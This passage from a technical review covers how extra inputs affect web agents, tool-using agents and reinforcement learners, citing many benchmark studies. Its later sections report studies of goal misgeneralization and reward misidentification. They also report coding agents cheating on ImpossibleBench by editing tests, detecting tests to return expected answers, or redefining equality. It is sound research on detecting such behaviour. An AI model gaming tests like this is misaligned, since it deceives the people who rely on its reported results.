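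More reasoning increased the gain from HTML for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but the weaker models still scored lower with HTML than with the accessibility tree. For gpt-oss-20b, higher reasoning effort raised the accessibility-tree score by 26 points and the HTML score by only 9, so the loss from HTML grew.

Part of the difference came from formatting. The HTML used tags to show which elements belong together, while the accessibility tree used indentation. GPT-5.1's gain from HTML fell from 17.5 points to 13.3 when both used tags, and Gemini's fell from 11.2 to 2.7 when both used indentation. Much of Gemini's gain may be due to the tags, but the direction of the effect stayed the same for all four models that Enomoto and colleagues tested this way.

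### Which tasks gained, and why

HTML helped with some types of task and hurt with others. Each entry below is the number of points that a task type added to or subtracted from a model's overall success rate when HTML replaced the accessibility tree:

| Task type | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1, high effort | o3-mini, high effort | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering lists | 60 | +11.8 | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
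| Sorting lists | 60 | 0.0 | +6.7 | +2.4 | −2.1 |
| Reading charts | 40 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Navigating menus | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Searching a knowledge base | 10 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Filling in forms | 50 | +1.2 | −1.8 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Ordering from a catalog | 90 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −5.5 | −11.2 |

These averages hide large effects on some groups of tasks. The 8.8 points GPT-5.1 gained from filtering correspond to about 29 more successes in 60 tasks, and the 11.2 points gpt-oss-20b lost on catalog orders correspond to about 37 fewer in 90. The stronger models gained a lot where HTML was useful and lost little elsewhere, while the weaker models had the opposite pattern.

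Enomoto and colleagues looked for the cause in the actions that the browser rejected. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named identifiers that did not exist on the page far more often. Gemini did too with 128 thinking tokens but not with 16,384, and GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed. The longer input therefore seems to make some models invent identifiers, and more thinking can prevent this in a model that is otherwise able to use the page.

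Agents, especially those using stronger models, also less often clicked on an element covered by another, an error that keeps the click from reaching its target. The HTML in this experiment included each element's z-index, a number that determines which of two overlapping elements is on top. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that stronger models use it to avoid covered elements. They did not test this by removing the z-index from the HTML, and the z-index may not be the only reason HTML helped.

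### Adding earlier pages

Enomoto and colleagues also added the accessibility trees from earlier steps to the current one. Adding four earlier steps raised the average input from 6,720 to 26,184 tokens, and adding nine raised it to 39,011. Both additions raised the success rate in all nine model settings they tested, usually by two to four percentage points. Gemini with little thinking gained the most, rising from 28.5% to 39.4%.

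Even the weaker models gained slightly from seeing earlier steps, although long histories often hurt robot policies trained on demonstrations. With nine earlier steps, gpt-oss-20b at high effort rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, whereas HTML had lowered its score by 18.8 points. The history was about two-thirds as long as the HTML, so length alone is unlikely to explain why HTML hurt performance.

The history seems to help the agent keep track of what it has already done. Agents with a history tended to repeat their previous action less often, and settings with less repetition had higher success rates. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents working from screenshots also often fell into loops without a history. One earlier screenshot brought a large improvement and four brought more, but longer histories brought no further gains.

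A shorter form of history keeps only what changed from one step to the next. Nine steps of changes took 13,670 tokens, about a third as many as the full history, and performed better than using no history in eight of the nine settings.

### Shortening the page

Very little of a page matters at any one step. In May 2026, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, measured how little by taking successful runs and removing parts of the HTML:

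1. The agent lists the elements, or parts of elements, that it considers relevant to its action.
2. The researchers delete these from the page and let the agent continue from that step. If it fails twice, they keep the list.
3. They shrink the list for as long as deleting what remains still makes the agent choose a wrong action.

The final lists averaged 1.93 items on WorkArena and 1.50 on WebLinx, a benchmark of recorded browsing. The method finds only information the agent had listed, so it can miss other necessary parts.

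A shortened page is useful only if it keeps these items. The share of cases in which a shortening method keeps all of them correlates strongly with how often an agent succeeds when using that method. Measuring this share for 11 methods in 32 configurations took 48 minutes of computing, compared with 232 hours for running the agents.

The best compromise was a pruning program that an automatic search had adapted to each benchmark. On WorkArena, it kept about a fifth of the HTML and cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, but the agent kept only 84% of its original success rate. On WebLinx, steps were 3.1 times as fast and the agent kept 89%. The agent used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Reading the unneeded parts of the page therefore hurt this model's success rate less than occasionally losing something it needed.

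Asking a language model to select the relevant elements preserves more of them than a simple search does, but it is slow. One such method, FocusAgent, took 106 seconds per WorkArena page, longer than a whole step took when the page was not shortened. The information needed also differs between sites, with text mattering most on WebLinx and attributes such as an element's value and identifier mattering more on WorkArena.

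Other evidence on shortening is mixed too. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) applied one set of pruning rules to three kinds of web agent, each with two models. The rules saved tokens in all six combinations, raised the success rate in three, and slightly lowered it in the other three.

In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (June 2026), Gaur and Lane proposed that agents should read pages less often. In their design, one model call reads the page and returns only the elements relevant to the task, and the model that plans never receives the raw page. The agent then carries out its plan without another reading call unless the address changes, a new interactive element appears, an action fails, or the page changes for reasons other than the agent's actions.

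Gaur and Lane argue that rereading whole pages makes agents lose track of their goal and repeat themselves, and that this happens regardless of a model's capability. The April results contradict the second claim, at least for tasks of up to 15 steps, because the strongest models gained from whole pages. The harm might still appear in longer tasks, where many pages accumulate in the input. Gaur and Lane ran no experiments, and they note that their design could miss a price that changes silently or leave out an element the planner needs.

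### Irrelevant text and rival text

Language models choose what to read through *attention*, which gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares. If the needed evidence has score s and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the evidence receives the share

eˢ / (eˢ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)).

A token that resembles the evidence can take a large share of attention away from it, while a token with a low attention score takes almost none. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* to show how the number of distractors that resemble the evidence limits accuracy.

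In their simplified model, the evidence has a score of at most γ, and N distractors have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the language model answers correctly only when the evidence receives at least half of the attention, a single distractor with a higher score than the evidence causes an error. Accuracy is therefore at most Φ(γ/σ)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

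If γ is three times σ, the limit is 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. If γ is 4.2 times σ, the limit is 87% even with 10,000. A model that is moderately better at telling evidence from distractors can therefore handle a hundred times as many of them, which may be why stronger models gain from long pages that overwhelm weaker ones. Real models use many attention steps, so the formula shows only how this kind of error grows.

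In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) compared the effects of longer text and similar text on five small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. With neutral filler, such as random words, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at least 96% accurate even at 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler consisted of similar statements about codes.

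This result is weaker evidence about distractors than it seems. Some of the filler statements gave a different code for the river in the question, and nothing marked the right one. A text of 32,000 tokens had about 50 such contradictions on average, so even a perfect reader could only guess. Added text makes an input richer in the sense of Blackwell's theorem only if the reader can separate it from the original, which was impossible here. When texts of up to about 2,000 tokens contained no contradiction, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, even with filler of the same form. Every text of 4,000 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the experiment does not show how similar but non-contradictory filler affects accuracy on long texts.

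Training can also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant text. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), scores on factual questions were 30–40% lower with documents that did not contain the answer than with no documents. Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%.

### Long lists of tools

Many agents can also call *tools*, which are functions that, for example, search a database or edit a file. The model usually receives a description of every tool, so each new tool lengthens its input. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that a model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time when given 15 tools and 78.2% of the time when given 640. Searching for suitable tools first and giving the model only a short list of them worked better.

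Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* warns that Claude models choose tools much less accurately when they have more than 30 to 50 available. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, letting the model look up tools when it needed them raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Failures fell by 49% for the older model and by 42% for the newer one.

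*Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026) reported a weaker effect for three models with downloadable weights. A component that preselected tools tended to help the two weaker models but not the strongest, and the benefit was not statistically clear even with 238 test cases. Leaving out useful information did more harm. When the models wrote code to call the tools, removing the description of what each tool returns lowered success by 22.7 points for one model and 39.5 for another.

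Tools also add possible actions, and a model may use them badly. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, gave the same tools to two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer. Over 309 tasks with five runs each, adding the tools raised the success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% for the version that reasons before acting, and lowered it from 25.4% to 19.5% for the version that doesn't. The version without reasoning made 97 calls to tools that didn't exist, though only in two tasks, and it more often declared a task finished when it wasn't. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the different results.

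Fan and colleagues also found that a shorter input can hurt an agent's performance because it is unfamiliar. Keeping fewer screenshots cut the input by about a third and lowered success by 3.9 points, but the loss disappeared after further training with the same shortened input.

### Newer models

The April comparison suggests that stronger models are more likely to gain from HTML. Developers have since released models much stronger than those it tested, so web agents should do better with a shorter page less often. Later tests of newer models have mostly used other kinds of input.

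Some of these tests support the prediction. *GraphNIAH* (2026) lengthened inputs from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, which was not a statistically significant drop. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 looked for faults that make websites hard to use with a keyboard. Adding observations about the page and its behavior raised the share of faults they found from 10% to 67%. Giving them more steps or more text about accessibility rules did not consistently help.

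But a newer model doesn't always gain more. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, tested agents on 100 browser tasks in which something changes or someone speaks between screenshots. They gave the agents transcripts of the speech, images from between the screenshots, and notes that the model wrote about what it had seen. Together, these additions raised every model's score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 38% to 82%.

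The extra images raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 10 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6, made little difference to GPT-5.4, and lowered the newer Gemini 3 Flash's score from 57% to 45%. Li and Shi found that extra images made Gemini 3 Flash's actions less accurate regardless of what the images showed. Most of these figures come from a single run of 100 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

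Some agents can now shorten their own input. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models that could decide when to replace parts of their history with a summary. The comparison was software that summarizes automatically when the input reaches 80% of its limit. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own input and 21% with automatic summaries. The advantage shrank as the limit rose.

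Models can also discard too much. When not told to wait until their input was 85% full, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarized much earlier and, at limits of 128,000 tokens and above, scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 also summarized early without the instruction, but its score did not change as much.

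## Predicting what an added input will do

The same extra input can help one agent and hurt another. Whole web pages raised GPT-5.1's success rate and lowered that of gpt-oss-20b, and a long history that spoils a robot policy trained on a few demonstrations can help once there are more. No known formula gives the size of the effect, or even its direction, for a new agent and a new input. Small experiments can still tell an engineer a good deal before a full training run:

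1. Estimate what the information could be worth by comparing agents that have it with agents that don't.
2. Compare the full input with a filtered one, to find out whether irrelevant inputs are what limits learning.
3. Repeat the comparison with several amounts of data.
4. Score each policy by running it, including in situations that differ from training.
5. Repeat the comparison with a stronger model, if the final system will use one.

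An added input can also change what an agent pursues, which its training score may not reveal, so behavior needs tests of its own.

### What the information could be worth

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) introduces POBAX, a set of tasks for testing agents with memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues call a task *memory-improvable* if an agent that receives more information about the state does better than one that receives less, with everything else as equal as possible. The less informed agent's performance is the floor and the other's is the ceiling. An engineer can make the same comparison for any proposed input, as long as they can give the ceiling agent the relevant facts directly.

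In the simplest POBAX task, the gain from memory can be calculated. An agent learns at the start of a hallway whether the reward at the far end will be up or down. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one −0.1. In a hallway of length n, the best agent with memory gets 4γ^(n+1), where γ is the discount factor. An agent without memory can only guess, so it averages 1.95γ^(n+1). Remembering the first observation is therefore worth about half of the achievable value.

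The ceiling has to match the input being considered. POBAX includes a version of the game Battleship in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. Perfect memory would give the agent a chart of all its hits and misses, but the full state also includes the ships' positions. No memory can reveal those positions, so using the full state as the ceiling would exaggerate how much memory could help. Tao and colleagues instead calculated the average score of a player that makes the best use of its past shots.

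A measured gap can also mislead. In several simulated walking tasks, recurrent networks that received only part of the state did better than memoryless networks that received all of it, apparently because they learned better for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Tao and colleagues also found that changing the number of simulations run in parallel could change the scores drastically, even with the same total experience. Each increase in network width also helped, but less than the one before. They therefore fixed the number of simulations, the network width and similar settings for each task, tuned the learning rate and similar parameters separately for each method, and ran the best version of each method 30 times.

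Most engineers can't do that many runs, and small tests are noisy. If two policies each succeed about half the time and an engineer tests each for 50 episodes, the measured difference in success rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing the error to 2.5 points takes 800 episodes per policy. These standard errors don't include the variation between training runs.

If the floor and the ceiling are equal, the information may be worthless, or something else may be limiting both agents. Tao and colleagues left one maze out of their benchmark because it was too difficult for all three memory methods they tested. Part of the difficulty was that the agent rarely finds the reward, and in such a task even a valuable input can look useless.

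### Whether distractors are the bottleneck

Suppose the ceiling is well above the floor, but an agent with the raw input doesn't come close to it. The input then contains useful information that the agent fails to extract. Liu and colleagues suggest a comparison that narrows down the cause. They train one agent on the full input, one on the inputs that pass their random-action test, and one on the true inputs alone, which they call the oracle:

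- If all three do about equally well, there is no need to select inputs.
- If the oracle does much better than the agent with the full input, and the filtered input closes the gap, distractors were the problem.
- If all three fail, the cause lies elsewhere, for example in exploration or in the design of the reward.

Some results fall in between. On the finger-spinning task, filtering raised the score from 365 but closed only slightly more than half the gap to the oracle.

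The oracle exists only in benchmarks, where researchers add the distractors themselves. With a real sensor, an engineer can replace the new input with random numbers in the same range, much as de Haan and colleagues did with the previous action. If the random numbers do as much harm as the sensor, the harm probably comes simply from having more inputs. If the sensor does more harm, its readings probably contain a misleading cue.

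The filter also doesn't measure how useful an input is. Liu and colleagues tested it on inputs that mixed a signal the agent controls with one it doesn't, and the filter kept inputs in which only about 5% of the variation came from the agent. Such an input may add more noise than information.

### Several amounts of data

A performance loss that shrinks with more data suggests overfitting, while one that persists suggests a misleading cue, a flaw in the learning method or an abstraction that is too coarse. Telling a shrinking loss from a persistent one takes more measurements than one might expect.

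Take the learner that chooses between two actions while five useless bits split its experience into 32 contexts. Compared with the achievable value, it loses 0.070 per choice after 64 tries of each action and 0.043 after 256. Suppose an engineer assumes that the loss has a permanent part b and a part that shrinks with the square root of the data, as in the overfitting bounds:

loss = b + c/√N.

The two measurements then give b = 0.016, which wrongly suggests that about a quarter of the initial loss is permanent. All of it eventually goes away, because useless bits don't lower the achievable value. The formula predicts a loss of about 0.03 after 1,024 tries, but the true loss is 0.011. A third measurement would have revealed the error.

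### A numerical forecast and how it fares

Liu and colleagues give one of the few formulas for predicting the damage from added inputs. They trained SAC on three tasks with 6, 24, 50, 100 and 150 distractors, with three runs per setting, and compared each return with the oracle's. When the ratio r of distractors to true inputs was at least 1, the agent's share of the oracle's return was roughly proportional to r^−1.71.

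Doubling r should then leave 2^−1.71, or 31%, of the return. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 1.08 to 2.23, so the remaining share could be from 47% to 21%.

In their main experiment, with five runs per setting, increasing the number of distractors from 50 to 100 left 46% of the return on walker_walk, 56% on cheetah_run and 67% on reacher_hard. All three losses were smaller than forecast.

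The formula can also forecast the share itself. Liu and colleagues calculate that the return should fall to half of the oracle's at a ratio of about 1.7, which implies a share of about 1.24 × r^−1.71:

| Task | Distractors | Ratio r | Forecast share of the oracle's return | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_walk | 50 | 2.1 | 35% | 115% |
| walker_walk | 100 | 4.2 | 11% | 53% |
| cheetah_run | 50 | 2.9 | 20% | 24% |
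| cheetah_run | 100 | 5.9 | 6% | 13% |
| reacher_hard | 50 | 8.3 | 3% | 1% |
| reacher_hard | 100 | 16.7 | 1% | 1% |

The forecast correctly predicts the collapse on reacher_hard and is roughly right for cheetah_run with 50 distractors. On walker_walk it predicts a loss of two-thirds, but SAC lost nothing. This was an easy test, because the formula came from the same tasks and learner.

Liu and colleagues report that returns fell below half at ratios of 4.2, 2.9 and 8.3, which they consider close enough to the forecast of 1.7. These are the lowest ratios in the main experiment at which the return was below half, so the actual crossing points are lower. On reacher_hard, the return had already collapsed at a ratio of 4 in the other set of runs. On walker_walk, the crossing point lies between 2.1 and 4.2, so the forecast is too low.

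There are several reasons to expect the formula to do worse elsewhere:

- The fit pools 13 points from three tasks, each an average of three runs that can differ widely. All the points with a ratio above 9 come from reacher_hard, while walker_walk contributes none above 6.3. The exponent therefore mixes the effect of the ratio with differences between the tasks.
- The formula has no floor. Once an agent fails completely, more distractors can't do much further damage, and the difference between a return of 12 and one of 8 is mostly noise.
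- The exponent depends on the learner. On walker_walk with 100 distractors, SAC kept 53% of the oracle's return, but TD3 kept only 18%.
- The kind of distractor matters, and so does the length of training. Luo and colleagues found milder damage in longer runs with purely random inputs.

Liu and colleagues call the fit descriptive and don't present the exponent as universal. An engineer could use the ratio as a warning sign and get a better forecast by doing a few pilot runs on the actual task with different numbers of added random inputs.

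### Reward models that rely on the wrong features

Held-out prediction error is a poor substitute for running a policy, as the cloned driving policies showed. It can mislead just as badly when a model learns the reward instead of the actions. In *preference-based reward learning*, people compare pairs of an agent's runs, and a model learns a reward that accounts for their choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the model's total rewards for two runs, it assumes that people prefer B with probability

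e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A reinforcement learning agent then maximizes the learned reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robot arms. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check the result. The reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons and received everything it needed to work out the true reward, along with irrelevant features such as joint angles:

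| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of a policy trained on the learned reward | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, since on the reaching task the failing policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one only 3.4. The failing policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the training data, faster joints went along with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward despite its small weight.

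Performance on the reaching task fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant features, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 4.0% to 5.3% and then to 10.0%. Such a small gain from so much more data suggests that the problem is a misleading cue rather than a shortage of data.

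A larger model didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, the larger of two reward models matched the true reward better on its training runs but worse on runs produced by the resulting policy. A more capable model can therefore improve the test score while making the behavior worse.

Removing irrelevant features did not help on the feeding task, because the misleading feature was relevant. Most training runs approached the person's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. The distance becomes negative once the spoon is past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

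Removing too many inputs is also harmful. In a separate experiment on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the relevant features, including those about the food, from the reward model. The resulting policy succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model received those features. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Yet a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The reward model needed information that the policy could do without, so designers should choose the inputs for each learned part separately.

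An extra input can also improve a reward model. On the scratching task, the model received all the low-level information it needed but never learned what counts as a scratch. Adding a feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats reward confusion as a form of causal confusion that arises while a model learns a reward. Its results come from simulated judges and a few small tasks. On a simpler running task, where the reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets.

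### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. It can lose its capabilities and get stuck or act senselessly. It can also still act capably but pursue something other than the reward it trained on, which they call *goal misgeneralization*.

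A well-known example uses the platform game CoinRun. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is always at the right end of the level in training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. A policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.2 points of average reward on such a training set, so even a small difference in reward can be enough for the agent to learn one goal rather than another.

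These experiments changed the game's levels rather than the agent's inputs, but they show how a cue in the observation can become a goal. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Either color or shape would have been enough to find the target in training, so adding color to a display that shows only shapes could change what an agent heads for without changing its training score.

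In another set of mazes, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys the agent already had. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures, which were there only to report its progress.

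Inspecting an agent's internals may not reveal its goal. In CoinRun, the critic assigned the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, which suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

They also give a formal definition. It compares two explanations of a run τ:

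p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first explanation averages over the rewards R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed policies d that pursue no goal. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or policy is beforehand. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new situation is low and the first explanation fits its runs better on average than the second. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

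The choice of training objective can reduce the risk. Suppose pursuing the wrong goal loses 10 points in 1 of 1,000 training levels and makes no difference in the rest. The average loss is 0.01 points, so a learner that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct the error. The worst-case *regret*, the largest shortfall from the best possible return in any level, is still 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when a learner approximately maximizes the average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

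*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. A better environment model reduces the agent's mistakes but also makes it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. A richer observation that improves the environment model could have the same effect, making the wrong goal more harmful.

### Tests that a coding agent can read

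Letting a coding agent read the software tests can improve its work by showing it what its program should do, but can also show it how to pass without doing it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often language models cheat in this way. They made the tests contradict the instructions, so that a test might demand 3 when the correct answer is 2. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so every pass counted as cheating. The benchmark contains 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which are fixes to real software projects, and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each task comes in two versions, one with a changed test and one with two tests that contradict each other.

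GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a changed test. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed.

Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks:

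- With hidden tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.
- With tests that the models could read but not change, performance on the original tasks recovered. Cheating fell for models that mainly edited tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but other forms of cheating remained possible.

The result for hidden tests is weak evidence about a model's inclination to cheat. A model that can't read an altered test can't determine which wrong answer would pass it, so lack of opportunity alone could explain the drop in cheating.

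Instructions had a large effect as well. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, offering a way to flag the task for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, another extra input, raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

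Later studies show that the measured rate depends on what counts as cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) lets models see up to three tests per problem and hides the rest. It counts a program as cheating if it copies test values or hard-codes answers. Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't enough, since an honest program can also have a bug. The rate is the share of cheating programs among those that pass the visible tests. If 50 of a model's 100 programs pass those tests and 10 of the 50 cheat, the rate is 20%. Dividing by all 100 programs would give 10% and make weaker models look more honest.

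*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) doesn't count reading the test files as cheating, but it does count any change to them, even if the program is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists subtler behaviors, such as writing code around the visible tests or choosing a fix by guessing how the grader will respond. A cheating rate from one of these studies therefore doesn't predict the rate in another.

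### From narrow tests to systems with wider inputs

Developers often test a system before deciding everything it will observe. A test on narrower inputs can understate or overstate what the later system can do, and the score may not indicate which. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b scored about the same when tested on short outlines of web pages, but those tests understated what Gemini 2.5 Flash could do with fuller input and overstated what gpt-oss-20b could do.

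Behavior is also hard to predict, because a test can make a system look better or worse than it will be. An evaluation with hidden tests would have found almost no cheating in models that cheated on about half of the tasks when they could read the tests. Zhong and colleagues also found that giving agents more tools on the SWE-bench tasks raised both their performance and their cheating. In contrast, the feeding robot that spilled food because its reward model lacked information did well once the model received that information. By design, cheating is the only way to pass ImpossibleBench, so its rates probably overstate how often the same models cheat on tasks they can solve.

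Such tests have a theoretical limit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but differ greatly in some other environment. If training could produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training environments, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in the other environment. The proof doesn't show how likely this is. Similarly, a test on narrow inputs can't distinguish two agents that differ only in how they respond to an input the test leaves out.

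A more informative test creates a conflict between the new input and the intended goal, as the misplaced coins and the altered software tests do. Even then, the number of trials limits the conclusion, because an agent that passes 100 independent trials without misbehaving could still have a misbehavior rate as high as 3% in such trials, at 95% confidence.

For capability, an engineer can turn the narrow score into a near-guarantee against a worse policy by keeping the old agent. If the agent with the new input does worse in realistic trials, the engineer keeps using the old one and loses only the effort spent on the comparison. Noisy results could still lead to the wrong choice. The theory assumes that an agent can always ignore extra information, and keeping the old agent restores that option.
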